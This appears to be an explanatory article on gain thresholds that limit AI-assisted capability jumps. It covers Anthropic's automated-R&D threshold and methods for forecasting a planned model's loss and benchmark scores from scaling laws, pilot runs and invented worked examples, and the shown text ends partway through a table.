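# Forecasting AI-assisted capability jumps before training versus detecting them afterward

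## What a gain threshold tests, and when it can be applied

A gain threshold limits how much an AI system's abilities may improve when other AI systems helped with the research behind the improvement. An assessor can apply it before or after training. In a forecast test, the assessor predicts the abilities of a model that a company plans to train and compares the prediction with the limit. In an after-training test, the assessor measures a model that already exists.

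Interest in these limits follows from a change in how AI companies work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, staff wrote their own code and documents. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots into their editors. Later, coding agents could write and edit whole files, and today's agents also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The trend could end in recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. Anthropic does not think it has reached that point. However, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes the argument that even before then, automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger on the company's list, such as help with biological weapons, would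 arrive very quickly.

A gain threshold limits how much AI assistance improves a model beyond what it would otherwise have been, rather than how capable the model is. A modest model can therefore exceed the threshold while a very strong one stays within it. To apply it, an assessor needs a baseline, a unit for measuring the gain, and some evidence that AI assistance contributed. Outsiders mostly lack that evidence. It would help if companies published how much of their research and development AI performs and how they divide their computing power among different uses, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

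### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Developing one starts with research, in which staff, and now AI agents, look for better architectures (the internal layout of the network), better data, faster code or better training methods. A change of this kind is AI-suggested if an AI system proposes or finds it.

Developers then try promising ideas in pilot runs, which are small training runs used to predict how a larger one will turn out. Ideas that do well go into pretraining, where a training program gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. A large pretraining run can occupy a cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, or copies of the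 unfinished model.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. Staff usually use the resulting model inside the company before the public gets access. This internal use matters for a gain threshold because it includes research on the next model.

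In practice the stages overlap. A developer may post-train one raw model several times, and staff may start using an early version while post-training continues. The order of the stages still determines what evidence an assessor has at each point.

| Stage | What exists by its end | How a gain threshold can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An idea, perhaps from an AI system | No model to test yet, but the developer can record where the idea came from |
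| Pilot runs | Small models trained with and without the change | Forecast test, before the full run starts |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints, then a raw model | Comparison of the forecast with the run's actual progress |
| Post-training | A usable model | After-training test, before staff rely on the model |
| Internal use | The same model at work in the company | After-training test, though the model may already be speeding up work on its successor |
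| Release | Outside users with access | After-training test, which outsiders can now repeat |

### The units of measurement

The quantity that developers can follow most closely during pretraining is pretraining loss, the average error of the raw model in predicting held-out text, meaning text that the developer kept out of the training data. For each word fragment in that text, the model gives a probability to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

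loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If the probability were one half, the loss would be ln 2, about 0.69, so lower is better. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 4 and 2 in these two cases, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

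Loss falls when a developer uses more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, or finds a better method. A compute multiplier measures the gain from a better method as how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. If the old method needs 2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain loss and the new method needs 10²⁴, the new method has a compute multiplier of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains in efficiency. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats effective compute as a measure of overall AI capabilities, with the multipliers coming from researchers and the training compute from chips.

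From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. The second condition was useful because a multiplier calculated from pretraining loss doesn't include post-training, which can add a great deal of capability.

A loss figure also doesn't show whether a model can repair a program or plan an experiment. Assessors test that with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single ability score. Cotra notes that Anthropic has an internal version called AECI. The index and effective compute are different scales, so a limit of "three times" on one can't be applied to the other without estimating a conversion between them.

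### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The clearest real example of a gain threshold is the one for automated research and development in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Meeting it triggers plans for tighter security, logging and reporting rather than an automatic halt. It can be met in either of two ways.

Under one test, substitution, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This tests what a model can do, regardless of the size of the latest improvement.

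The other route, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, is the one that works as a gain threshold. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the faster of two rates: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually good release cannot set the second rate.

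Anthropic's policy also requires it to be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows why such a condition is needed. Three of the four measures in that analysis, including the ECI, sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models, with the reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. An index can show such a speed-up, but not whether people or AI did the research behind it. Anthropic's condition is fairly easy to satisfy, because "plausible" is much weaker than "shown" and the policy puts no number on "substantially".

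Finally, the cause must make even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic reworded the threshold in July 2026 to address progress that is steady or slowing overall, but dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company decided that such progress would not count, since a slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI. A stricter rule that compared each model with what the developer could have built without AI help would count it. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but concedes that it has proven difficult to put into operational terms.

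### What doubling the rate means in numbers

"Double the rate" is easy to misread, and Anthropic works through an example in a footnote. If in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much compute and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18 times. Growth of 18 times in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because the rate is measured on a logarithmic scale.

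If the supply of chips does not change, most of the extra growth has to come from better methods. With compute still growing 3 times a year, efficiency must grow 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling the rate of overall progress through methods alone therefore requires methods to improve three times as fast.

The factor of three depends on the footnote's even split between compute and efficiency. If c is the logarithm of yearly compute growth and e the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth, efficiency has to improve 2 + c/e times as fast as before. This gives 3 for an even split and 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as efficiency. Cotra's estimate, "perhaps ~2.5-3x faster", covers the same range.

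Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because they also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which compute and researchers' time matter about equally. In that model, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in multipliers, or roughly 4 to 9 times once she widens her range to 2–3x for uncertainty. The exact figures depend on the model, but the gap between productivity and progress explains a correction that Anthropic (2026) made in April. Readers of an earlier version could have taken the threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. The company clarified that it meant a doubling of aggregate progress, which is far harder to reach.

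The choice of baseline can also change the threshold substantially. If Anthropic's fastest three generations without much AI help had grown 12-fold a year (an invented figure) instead of 9-fold, the new rate would have to reach 144-fold a year rather than 81-fold.

### Observing or expecting

The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic meet its threshold either by measuring finished models and finding that progress has doubled, or by forecasting that it will. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the second option in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, declaring the threshold met on the basis of future models rather than current ones.

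If an assessor forecasts before training that a planned run would break the limit, the developer can drop the AI-suggested change, shrink the run or wait, and there is no over-limit model to guard or restrict. But the forecast may be wrong. If it is too low, it allows a jump that the limit was meant to stop, and if it is too high, it blocks an acceptable run, a mistake that is hard to discover because the model was never trained. Anthropic had trouble with a related kind of prediction in 2024. Its policy at the time mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between current models and a dangerous level of ability, but the company admitted that its techniques could not predict that buffer confidently and that it had relied on empirical observation and rough estimates instead.

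After training, an assessor can measure the model itself by running benchmarks, setting long tasks, and working on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and tuning that bring out what a model can do. But by then the developer has already used the compute, someone could steal the weights, and staff may already be using the model. The results can therefore inform decisions about the model's use, but not the decision to create it.

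The delay is greater for a threshold defined by a rate, because it takes several models to establish a rate. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. According to Zinner, Anthropic's filings support this. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

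### A planned run with a limit of three

A hypothetical case with invented numbers helps compare the two tests. A developer plans a pretraining run of 10²⁵ operations and wants to use a new training method suggested by one of its AI systems. A rule limits the new model to at most three times the baseline's effective compute when AI research assistance has contributed to it. The baseline is the same run with the developer's existing method.

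Both versions of the run use 10²⁵ operations, so they differ only in the new method's compute multiplier. If the multiplier is 2, the model has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit of 3 × 10²⁵, and passes. If it is 4, the model has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ and fails. Nobody knows the multiplier at full scale before the run, so in a forecast test the assessor has to infer it from much smaller pilot runs. In an after-training test the assessor has the finished model but, as in the forecast test, still has to estimate the old method's baseline, because the developer did not also train a model that way with 10²⁵ operations.

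The invented limit applies to a single run, whereas Anthropic's threshold applies to the pace of progress over time. The limit would allow a gain of exactly 3 times, which equals one normal year of efficiency progress in Anthropic's footnote. If the developer made three such gains within a year, and they multiplied in full, efficiency would rise 27 times. If compute also grew 3 times, the combined growth would be 81-fold, which counts as a doubled rate, even though no single run had exceeded the limit.

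## Forecasting a planned model's loss from smaller runs

To apply the limit in the invented case, an assessor first needs the baseline, which is the loss the old method would have reached with 10²⁵ operations. The usual way to estimate it is to train a ladder, a series of pilot runs of increasing size, then fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned size. An error in the baseline affects both the forecast test and the after-training test.

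The compute for a planned run is fairly easy to calculate in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an AI chip from NVIDIA, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take a little over five weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because the known scaling laws describe performance as a function of it.

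### The formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of a model, the amount of training data or the compute. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who popularised it in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + B·N^(−b) + G·D^(−g)

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (essentially the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. B and G set the size of those two terms, and the exponents b and g set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

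Every token passes through the whole network during training, so compute is about 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that if the developer always picks the split with the lowest loss, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

L = E + A·C^(−a), where a = b·g/(b + g)

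C is the training compute, A is the loss above the floor at one unit of compute, and a sets how fast that excess shrinks. If b and g are both 0.2, a is 0.1.

With exponents this small, lowering loss takes a lot of compute. Zhao and Ren (2026) state in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, where a is the exponent, so an exponent of 0.1 requires 1,024 times as much. Small exponents also complicate the use of a gain threshold, because a small error in a forecast loss becomes a large error when the assessor converts it into compute.

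### Choosing the sizes of the pilot runs

The compute-only formula assumes that every run on the ladder splits its compute well between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data as compute increases. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues note that developers who followed the 2020 rule under-trained their early language models, making them too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

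In 2024, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in which parameters the two teams counted, how slowly they raised the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether they adjusted other settings for each model size. These choices affect small models most, so they can distort the lower end of a curve that forecasters then extend by a factor of a hundred or more. An assessor needs to know how the developer made these choices, and that it made them the same way for every run.

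The example below uses 20 tokens per parameter, and all of its losses are invented. One unit of compute is 10²¹ operations.

| Run | Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss with the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 unit | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.500 |
| Pilot | 10 units | 9.1 billion | 183 billion | 2.335 |
| Pilot | 100 units | 29 billion | 577 billion | 2.205 |
| Planned size | 10,000 units | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2.018 (forecast) |

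The three pilots together use 111 units, or about 1 per cent of the planned run.

### Tuning each pilot

Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, which is how much text each step uses. A scaling law describes the lowest loss attainable at each model size, so a badly tuned small pilot run has a loss above the curve and distorts the fit.

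Lourie and colleagues tested how much hyperparameter tuning is needed to fit an accurate scaling law. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million to make decisions along the way, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew hyperparameter settings at random and kept the best results. With 4 settings per size they found no law, and with 16 the results were too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

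Other choices mattered less. The team tried six ways of counting parameters, and all of them gave a reasonable scaling law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98 per cent, but a recognisable law appeared even without it.

Tuning matters so much because small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer that tunes every model size lightly will therefore tend to overstate the loss of its smallest models the most, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large run too low. If a threshold is based on a new method's gain over an old one, this error makes the old method look better than it is and the gain look smaller.

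Thorough tuning is practical for the smallest models in a ladder. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. In the invented example, trying 256 settings on the smallest pilot would use 256 units, about 2.6 per cent of the planned run. Trying them on the 100-unit pilot would use 25,600 units, more than twice the planned run. The developer would therefore have to find good settings on small models and apply them to larger ones. The finding that larger models are easier to tune makes this plausible, though the largest model in that experiment was about a thousand times smaller than the one in the invented example.

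### Fitting the curve and extending it

To fit the curve, a program searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. It usually starts from many different guesses and keeps the best result. In the invented example the answer is E = 1.70, A = 0.80 and a = 0.10. The forecast for the planned size is then

L = 1.70 + 0.80 × 10,000^(−0.10) = 1.70 + 0.80 × 0.398 = 2.018

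With three times the compute, the old method would reach a loss of 1.985. The limit of three therefore corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.033, or 1.6 per cent, so the forecast's error must be well below that.

Suppose the developer gets the exponent slightly wrong, at 0.09, and the other constants right. The forecast becomes 2.049. On the correct curve, the old method would reach that loss with about 4,000 units of compute instead of 10,000, so the forecast is off by a factor of 2.5 in compute. An assessor who relied on the wrong curve would credit a new method with a 2.8-fold compute gain even if it were no better than the old one.

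A careful developer would notice this mistake, because the wrong curve misses the 100-unit pilot by 0.024. Errors in the floor are harder to notice. Suppose an unusually lucky run gives the 100-unit pilot a loss of 2.200 instead of 2.205. Because the formula has three constants, a curve can still pass exactly through all three pilots, but with a floor of 1.56 and an exponent of 0.084. The forecast falls to 1.996, an error equivalent to a factor of 2.1 in compute. If the developer had known that the floor was 1.70, the same lucky run would have caused an error equivalent to a factor of only about 1.2 in compute.

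Leaving out the floor can make forecasts less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. Adding the floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22 to 6 per cent in one model family and from 22 to 10 per cent in another.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same weakness in real data. They estimated the law several times from separate samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out because the estimated floors varied widely. They warn that comparing two curves extrapolated far enough amounts to comparing two guesses at the floor.

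They also calculate which pilot runs affect the forecast most, using a simplified scaling law with a known loss floor. With four evenly spaced model sizes and a target one step above the largest, an error at the largest pilot carries over to the forecast in full. An error at the smallest carries over at half its size with the opposite sign, and an error at the second smallest has no effect. Under these assumptions, the best plan includes many small pilots but spends most of its compute on a few large ones.

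Even a large set of pilot runs may not determine the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for curves that fit the same pilots about equally well but diverge when extrapolated. On artificial data, at 300 times the range of the pilots, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four sets of real pilot runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard method's search had stopped 2 to 180 per cent short of the best fit.

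These are the most extreme curves the data allow, so they overstate the error of a typical forecast. But it would still be misleading to give an assessor a single fitted curve as if it were the only one consistent with the pilot runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that calculates the highest and lowest forecasts among all the near-best fits. A developer could report that range next to its central forecast.

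### Checking the curve on larger runs

Before trusting the curve at full size, the developer can test it on a pilot left out of the fit. This pilot should be larger than the others, to test how well the curve extrapolates. In the invented example, a pilot of 1,000 units would have a loss of 2.101. The curve with the wrong exponent predicts 2.130, and the one with the wrong floor predicts 2.088. If repeated runs of the same pilot differ by less than 0.005, the developer can detect both mistakes. But this pilot takes a tenth as much compute as the planned run, and nine times as much as the other three pilots together.

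Published tests give an idea of how accurate such forecasts are. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* also fits curves to 221 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with up to 4 billion parameters, and tests them on 24 larger ones. A power law had an average error of 1.34 per cent, and a more flexible curve 0.79 per cent. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on 112 large-compute runs after fitting them to runs that used less compute. The formula it proposes had an average error of 0.60 per cent, about a quarter of the error from Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The older law did worst for models with a near-optimal split between parameters and data, where its error was 3.47 per cent. In the invented forecast, an error of 1 per cent is equivalent to a factor of about 1.9 in compute, and an error of 3.47 per cent to a factor of seven or more.

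OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a frontier model's loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a scaling law, with compute as the only input and a floor on the loss, to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, with what the report calls high accuracy. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started but used none of the run's partial results, so it could have made the same prediction before committing the compute. This shows that such forecasts can work for frontier models, but it is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish afterwards.

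Delphi, a series of open models of increasing size from the Marin project, is better evidence because the team registered its forecast in advance. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, reports that the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of the largest run, which used 10²³ operations. The forecast needed 300 times less compute than that run. In the invented example, an error of 0.2 per cent would correspond to a factor of only about 1.1, well within a limit of three.

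However, accuracy depended heavily on the details of the fit. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for seven Delphi runs that were larger than the 81 used for fitting. The Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a standard Chinchilla-type law fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. The paper's own method, which uses machine learning to correct such a law, did best overall with an average error of 0.009, but its error grew from 0.005 at 10²¹ operations to 0.032 at 10²³. Delphi's runs shared one training recipe, so forecasting them is more like forecasting a baseline, where the developer extends a method it already knows, than forecasting the results of a new method.

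### Stating an interval

A forecast of 2.018 is of little use to an assessor without a range. Resampling the pilots at random many times, refitting the curve each time and reporting the spread of the forecasts gives a range that is too narrow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that this range includes how much the fitted curve moves but leaves out how far a new run is likely to land from the curve.

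The paper recommends conformal prediction, which bases the range on the developer's own forecasting errors. The developer fits the curve to the smaller pilots only, forecasts the larger ones and records each error. It then makes the interval around the new forecast wide enough to cover, say, 90 per cent of those errors. The method assumes that the next error will resemble the recorded ones. That is less plausible when the planned run is 100 times larger than the largest pilot, as in the invented example, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests.

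If the hypothetical developer's past errors were within 1 per cent, its interval would run from 1.998 to 2.039. That corresponds to about 5,400 to 19,200 units of compute with the old method, a factor of 3.6, which exceeds the limit of three. The developer should therefore report the interval in compute as well as in loss, because 1 per cent either way sounds much more precise than it is for this purpose.

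### Signs of a bad forecast

Most of the warning signs appear before the full-size run begins. The clearest is a held-out pilot whose loss falls outside its predicted interval. A pattern in the errors can be just as informative. Errors on both sides of the curve may be noise, but if the largest pilots all lie on the same side, the slope or the floor is probably changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a shift in the training data mixture, an optimisation fault and a change of regime as possible causes. Zhao and Ren recommend repeating pilots with different random seeds, which shows how much scatter to expect from chance alone.

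A forecast can also depend on arbitrary choices. The developer can test for this by dropping one pilot run, changing the fitting program's starting guesses, or switching to another reasonable formula. If the planned model's forecast loss then moves by more than the stated interval, the interval is too narrow, even if each curve matches the pilots well.

Lourie and colleagues add two checks on tuning. Near the best settings, the losses from a random search should follow a particular statistical distribution, and if they don't, the search has probably missed the optimum. Tuning should also get easier as the pilots get larger. If it doesn't, settings found on small models may fail on the large one, and its loss could end up above an otherwise correct curve.

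None of these checks can reveal a problem that begins only above the size of the largest pilot, such as training that becomes unstable at full size. The developer can narrow the gap between the largest pilot and the full run by running a larger pilot. In the invented example, the 1,000-unit pilot would cut the extrapolation from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. Even a perfect forecast would give only the loss, which is an indirect guide to what the model can do.

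## Turning a forecast loss into a forecast of abilities

In the invented example, the developer forecast that the old method would reach a loss of 2.018. To estimate what a model with that loss could do, an assessor also has to predict its benchmark scores. The assessor can convert the forecast loss into a score, fit scores directly to training compute, or extend the trend in existing models' scores.

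Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. If so, a model that predicts text better should also be better at most other tasks, which is a reason to start a forecast of abilities from loss.

### From loss to a benchmark score

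The developer has a curve that predicts loss from compute. The developer then runs each pilot on a benchmark, plots the scores against the losses and fits a second curve. This curve is often S-shaped, because a score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. The predicted score is the second curve's value at the forecast loss.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) is an early example, which fitted the average error on 17 benchmarks. Training the models for this fit took about 1,000 hours on an A100 chip, ten times as long as training the models for the loss curve alone. The two largest test models had 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and each used less than a thousandth of the compute in the invented run.

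Suppose the developer in the invented example fits this curve, where L is the loss:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 2.05)))

| Model (all numbers invented) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 1 unit | 2.500 | 1% |
| Pilot, 10 units | 2.335 | 5% |
| Pilot, 100 units | 2.205 | 18% |
| Planned size, old method | 2.018 | 58% |
| Planned size, at the limit of three | 1.985 | 66% |

On this benchmark, the limit of three makes a difference of 8 percentage points. Even with the old method, an error of 1 per cent in the forecast loss could put the score anywhere from 53 to 63 per cent. The new curve adds another source of error. If its midpoint were 2.03 instead of 2.05, the largest pilot's score would fall by about 3 points, but the forecast would fall by 5.

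The conversion works only if models with equal loss have equal ability. According to Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that this holds if the pretraining data stay the same, even when the scale, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) changes. In the invented case, the AI-suggested change is a new training method, so a curve fitted to models trained with the old method should still apply. If the AI had suggested a new data mixture, the developer would have to fit the curve again.

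Scores on individual benchmarks often don't follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Other studies have found tasks on which scores jump suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover.

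The 39 per cent figure includes only tasks that fit a linear law, so some of the remaining tasks may follow another predictable curve. Averages also tend to be smoother than the individual results they combine. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, although performance on individual problems sometimes worsened with scale. An assessor can therefore trust a forecast of a broad index more than a forecast of one dangerous skill.

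### Measuring progress before a model can solve the task

Small pilots often score close to zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves little to fit a curve to. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by showing a model an expert's worked solution. At each token, they record the probability the model gave the expert's next token, that token's rank, and how uncertain the model was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps of the solution.

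The team combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens and tested the resulting 80 proxy metrics on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks. For each test, it chose the best combination using four benchmarks and then ranked the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

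That low figure is consistent with the finding on equal loss, because these models came from six families with different data and post-training. But it means an assessor shouldn't use raw loss to compare models from different companies.

The team's other experiment is more relevant to a gain threshold. The team extrapolated benchmark accuracy from early checkpoints to later ones across an 18-fold range of compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. But the invented run needs a 100-fold extrapolation from its largest pilot. The developer could calculate these metrics on its pilots, and again on early checkpoints if the run goes ahead.

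### Do abilities appear abruptly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If such jumps are real, a curve fitted to small pilot runs can fail to predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that whether a jump appears depends heavily on the metric, and that a sharp jump on one metric can be a smooth rise on another.

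Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. Gradual improvement on single steps therefore produces a sharp rise in the score for the whole task.

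This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. In one study they cite, Du and colleagues (2024) link some jumps to thresholds that pretraining loss must fall below before performance on a task starts to improve.

Even where the metric creates the jump, assessors still need to forecast it. Someone who uses the model to attack a computer network needs the whole attack to work, so an assessor can't just switch to the smoother metric of success per step. A developer can forecast the success rate per step and convert it into a rate for the whole task, but the conversion magnifies errors. In the ten-step example, an assessor who expects a success rate of 90 per cent per step when the true rate is 95 per cent will expect the model to complete 35 per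 cent of tasks instead of 60 per cent.

A loss curve also doesn't show which ability will come next. A contribution to the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* illustrates this with an imagined conversation in which a forecaster can extend the loss curve as far as anyone likes but can't name the next skill to emerge. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that when OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

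### From compute directly to a score

A developer can also skip loss and fit benchmark scores to training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that this works better because the two-step method compounds the errors of both steps. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^a

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust the scores so that guessing counts as zero. With an invented exponent of 0.2, a model that scores 50 per cent would reach 65 per cent with ten times the compute and 76 per cent with a hundred times.

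The team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. Errors ranged from half a point on a science test to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

An error of 2 points would be small enough to be useful in the invented example, where the limit corresponds to 8 points. But the planned run in that example is 100 times larger than the largest pilot, compared with 6.7 times in the study. The team also excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and under that rule the developer would have to exclude its smallest pilot and perhaps its second smallest.

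*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested longer extrapolations on GSM8K. It used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute in the same family, which had 12 billion parameters. The forecasts became reliable only when at least one of the smaller training runs used about 1/100 of the target's compute or more. The error then levelled off at about 10 per cent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, or 3 to 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50 per cent. When the model had 10,000 attempts at each problem, the required fraction rose to about 1/30.

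The same team also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model gave to a correct reference solution. The final forecasts were about as accurate as those from the compute formula. However, the constants of the reference-solution formula were already stable when the team fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, while those of the compute formula stabilized only within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The reference-solution formula is therefore a useful second check when a developer's pilots are small.

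These experiments used raw models or their checkpoints. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked how well a model can do after post-training, given its pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 models to estimate a capability boundary for each of six benchmarks. The boundary is the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics.

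They then fitted boundaries to the models of one period and tested them on the next period's models. On four benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so newer models exceeded the earlier fitted boundary more often than intended.

This result is weaker than it may seem. By design, 2 per cent of models exceed the boundary, so an error of 2 percentage points can mean that twice as many do. The check also covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it tested the boundary on newer models but not on larger ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, and an AI-suggested change could be such a recipe.

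### What post-training adds at the same loss

Two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with very different abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a useful way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the argument.

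| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |

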